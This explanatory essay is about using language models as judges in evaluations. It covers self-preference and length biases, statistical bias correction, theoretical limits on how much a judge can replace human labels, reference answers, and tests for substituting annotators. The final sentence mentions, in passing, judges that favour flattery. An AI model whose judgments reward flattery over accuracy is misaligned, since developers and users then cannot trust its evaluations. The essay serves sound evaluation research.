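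Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions if the tested models are right wherever the judge is. Real models get some questions wrong that the judge gets right. The researchers had Llama 3 70B, which was itself right 79% of the time, mark ten leading models of July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not reversed.

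A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the truth on 95% of items, its estimate of a model's success rate can be five points too high or too low, and the error can differ from one model to the next. In the worst case, the developer could trust the order of two models only if they were more than ten points apart. The best models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing the right order would take agreement above 99%.

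### Biases in recent judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. Because a model's own answer might deserve a high rank, the researchers compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged consultations with a simulated patient.

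Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, so the judges probably weren't deliberately favouring their own answers. More likely, whatever leads a model to recommend a treatment also leads it to favour answers that recommend the same one. No physicians ranked the answers, so the study measures how much the judges differ from one another but not how accurate they are.

Using a different model from the same family may not help much. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of text about images, found a positive bias in nine of the 12 cases where one Qwen model judged another.

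Judges also respond to length. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. The position of an answer also affects judgments, as it did for PaLM 2 L, but this bias is the easiest to handle. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers for every judge and subtracted the average effect of each position from the ranks.

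Comparing an AI judge with people can reveal biases that don't have a name. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had experts spend more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 business problems, and had an AI judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the same answers. On a five-point scale, the judge overrated the best model (4.54, against the experts' 4.14) and underrated the worst (2.72, against 3.04). On checklists of what each answer should contain, it underrated the best model by 0.9 percentage points and the worst by 10.6. A correction measured on one model would therefore have been wrong for another.

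The judge still ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did. Its rankings of individual answers also correlated better with each expert's than the experts' did with one another. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of its exaggerated scores, and conclude that AI judges don't represent human judgement. That seems too harsh, because on this evidence the judge could have identified the best of the six models, even though it couldn't have accurately measured how good that model was.

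### Subtracting the bias

Nobody can list all of a judge's biases in advance, but a developer can measure their combined effect. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of items, N. People label a smaller number, n, and the judge scores those as well. Then

estimate = judge's average on the N items + (human average − judge's average, both on the n items)

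Suppose the judge passes 87.6% of 100,000 replies about blood tests. Physicians label 1,000 other replies and pass 91.0% of them, while the judge passes 88.6% of the same 1,000. The judge is 2.4 points too strict on that sample, so we estimate that physicians would pass 87.6 + 2.4, or 90%, of the 100,000. Xia and colleagues use the same idea to correct the training loss.

The physicians have to label their replies before they see the judge's verdicts, because rubber-stamping would hide the bias they are meant to measure.

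As with Frankel and colleagues' method, it can be better to apply only part of the correction. A more general version puts a weight, w, on the judge:

estimate = human average on the n items + w × (judge's average on the N items − judge's average on the n items)

With w = 1 this is the first formula, and with w = 0 the judge has no effect. The second part corrects for an unrepresentative sample. In the example, the judge passed the labelled replies slightly more often than the rest, which suggests they were a little better than average, so the formula lowers the physicians' figure.

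### What a judge adds to 1,000 labels

The best weight, and the value of the judge, depend on how well its verdicts correlate with the true ones. Take a model that succeeds on 90% of items, and a judge that recognises 92% of its successes and 52% of its failures. Out of 1,000 items, the verdicts would be:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes (900) | 828 | 72 |
| Real failures (100) | 48 | 52 |

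The judge is right on 880 items, so the agreement rate is 88%. The squared correlation, ρ², is

ρ² = (0.828 − 0.9 × 0.876)² / (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.876 × 0.124) ≈ 0.16

The numerator compares how often the judge passes a real success with how often that would happen if its verdicts were unrelated to the truth. The denominator adjusts for how much the true and judged results each vary.

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, n human labels are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Here, 1,000 labels are worth about 1,190, and the best weight is only 0.36. Subtracting the full bias instead would make 1,000 labels worth about 750, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

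A judge that is right 88% of the time adds so little because it makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 items, and the developer is trying to count 100 failures. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's success rate, ρ² can't exceed one half. They also prove that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) using these pass/fail scores can make n human labels worth more than n / (1 − ρ²). Under that condition, the judge can therefore at most double the value of the human labels, however many items it scores.

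Agreement alone doesn't show how close a judge comes to that limit. The judges in this table all grade a model that succeeds 90% of the time, and each agrees with the truth on 90% of items.

| Judge's mistakes per 1,000 items | ρ² | Value of 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| 50 false alarms and 50 missed failures | 0.20 | 1,250 |
| 100 missed failures | 0 | 1,000 |

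The last judge passes everything, so it never helps, but a developer who looked only at its agreement rate would think it was as good as the others.

The number of labels a developer needs also depends on the precision it wants. These are approximate figures for a 95% margin of error on a success rate of 90%:

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With the 88% judge | At the theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
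| 5 points either way | 140 | 120 | 70 |
| 2 points either way | 860 | 730 | 430 |
| 1 point either way | 3,460 | 2,900 | 1,730 |

EuroExec's experts needed about 50 minutes to grade one answer. At that pace, 860 labels would take around 720 hours, and using the 88% judge would save about 110 of those hours. The developer would also have to collect new labels for the next model, because the judge's bias may be different for that model.

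### Tests on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues measured ρ² on two benchmarks to see how many human labels a judge could save in practice. On MMLU, the judge's answers replaced the answer key. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chat assistants, GPT-4's choices replaced those of experts who had picked the better of two models' responses. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the 58 experts were mostly graduate students and cast about 3,000 votes.

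When AI judges gave a plain right or wrong, they less than doubled the value of a human label, except when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. The value stayed below double even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, although that model is weaker than GPT-4 and the theorem's condition may not hold. On MMLU, the gain was often much smaller. Letting the judge give a probability instead helped a little, and Llama 3.1 405B then slightly more than doubled the value of a human label when it judged Llama 3 70B.

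All these models are old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the tested model, not on how good either is. A developer testing its best model today is in the same position as GPT-4's developers were, because it has no stronger model to use as a judge.

The theorem is about measuring a model, and it doesn't limit what AI labels can do in training. In Lee and colleagues' study, people liked summaries from a model trained on AI labels as much as those from a model trained on human labels. The theorem also applies to human labellers. If crowdworkers agreed with physicians on 88% of items and made the same pattern of mistakes as the AI judge, their labels would add just as little to 1,000 physician labels.

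### Ways around the limit

The limit of two no longer applies if judging is easier than doing the task. For example, it may be hard to write a program that passes a difficult test but easy to spot that a program deletes the user's files. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model has failures, each label can be worth up to four labels instead of two. In the 90% example, a judge with 97% agreement and evenly split mistakes would make 1,000 labels worth about 3,300.

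A stronger judge has the same effect, and so does a harder test. The first helps a developer testing a small, cheap model. As for harder tests, the best model in EuroExec solved only 57% of the tasks, so a judge could agree with human labels more often than that without being very accurate. But even when the theorem's condition doesn't apply, a judge may not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. If it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on such a test, and its mistakes were split evenly between passing wrong answers and failing right ones, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be worth about 1,540 human labels alone.

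Developers can also choose more carefully which items people label, for example by grouping items by the judge's confidence and collecting more human labels where that confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues found that, at the frontier, a judge still rarely more than doubled the value of labels collected this way.

The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that accept a little bias in return for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with two error rates of the judge: how often it catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. The human labels give a plausible range for each error rate, and the method keeps its estimates within those ranges. Its squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, or up to 30% lower when the researchers also grouped items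 by the judge's confidence. If squared error falls in proportion to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. These are the best results, and the gains were largest where human labels were scarce, so most developers should expect smaller gains.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

The judge also tends to make mistakes in predictable places. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The researchers tested how well AI judges could tell the correct response from the incorrect one in a pair.

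GPT-4o judged responses using its own answer as a reference. Its kappa with the experts (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Averaging over all the questions would have hidden how unreliable the judge was on the ones it couldn't answer.

Reference answers written by people improved every judge. With them, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better than GPT-4o did without them. But a wrong reference was worse than none. In a separate comparison, limited to questions that GPT-4o could answer, its kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a reference that people had altered to make it wrong. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed that they were correct, gave 0.61, so checking an answer may be nearly as useful as writing one. People do need to check, since Krumdick and colleagues found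 faults in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench had supplied to judges as references.

The experts who marked the responses also saw the human references, which probably raised their agreement with judges who saw the same text. Reference answers still seem worth the effort, because each took about an hour to write and check and the developer can reuse it for every later model, whereas a verdict covers only one response. A reference also makes judging easier than answering, which is the first way around the theorem.

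Judges don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that conflicted with what the judges had learned, and the judges often didn't grade by them. This could matter when a medical guideline changes after the judge is trained.

References can also do harm where many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the information given to three AI judges. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about house extensions and replied that they didn't give the cost of a second floor. A judge that was given only the reply passed it three times. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

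Across a larger set of texts, showing the source raised the judges' accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%, where 50% is chance. Using a more expensive judge made much less difference. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary next to the article undid 82% of the precision gained from showing the article. Presumably the judge counted harmless differences from the reference as errors. Similarly, a reference reply about ferritin would help a judge check the unit conversion, but might lead it to mark down a reply that was equally kind in different words.

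### When may a judge replace a labeller?

Developers often want to know something simpler than a model's exact success rate, namely whether they could use the judge where they would otherwise hire another labeller. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

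1. Set one labeller aside.
2. For each item, see whether the AI's label or that person's label is closer to the labels of the others. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the AI does at least as well as the person, after allowing it a margin because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for each labeller. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

The AI is allowed a margin of 10 percentage points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts, so it can pass while being noticeably worse than the experts it replaces. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, where the experts agreed with one another on only 66% of comparisons.

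The results also varied within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who tested only the overall score could unknowingly use a judge for features it rates poorly.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which large projects rarely meet. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and compares agreement within the all-human and mixed panels. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the data. By default, the AI passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.40 after allowing for chance, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.34.

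Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The AI passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. On a set of images with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

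That is far fewer than the table of margins requires, because passing doesn't mean the judge is unbiased. In the earlier example, the judge was 2.4 points too strict. With 100 labels, the margin of error on that bias is about seven points either way, so the developer couldn't distinguish the bias from zero. Detecting it would take roughly 800 labels.

The extended test is least informative about comparisons of AI outputs. When people hardly agree, replacing one of them with anything has little effect on the level of agreement, and Omar and colleagues found that even random labels could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that. A judge that follows the majority can also pass while ignoring a minority, unless the developer tests each group separately.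 If the judge and the labellers all favour flattery, replacing a labeller with the judge won't lower agreement, so the judge will pass.
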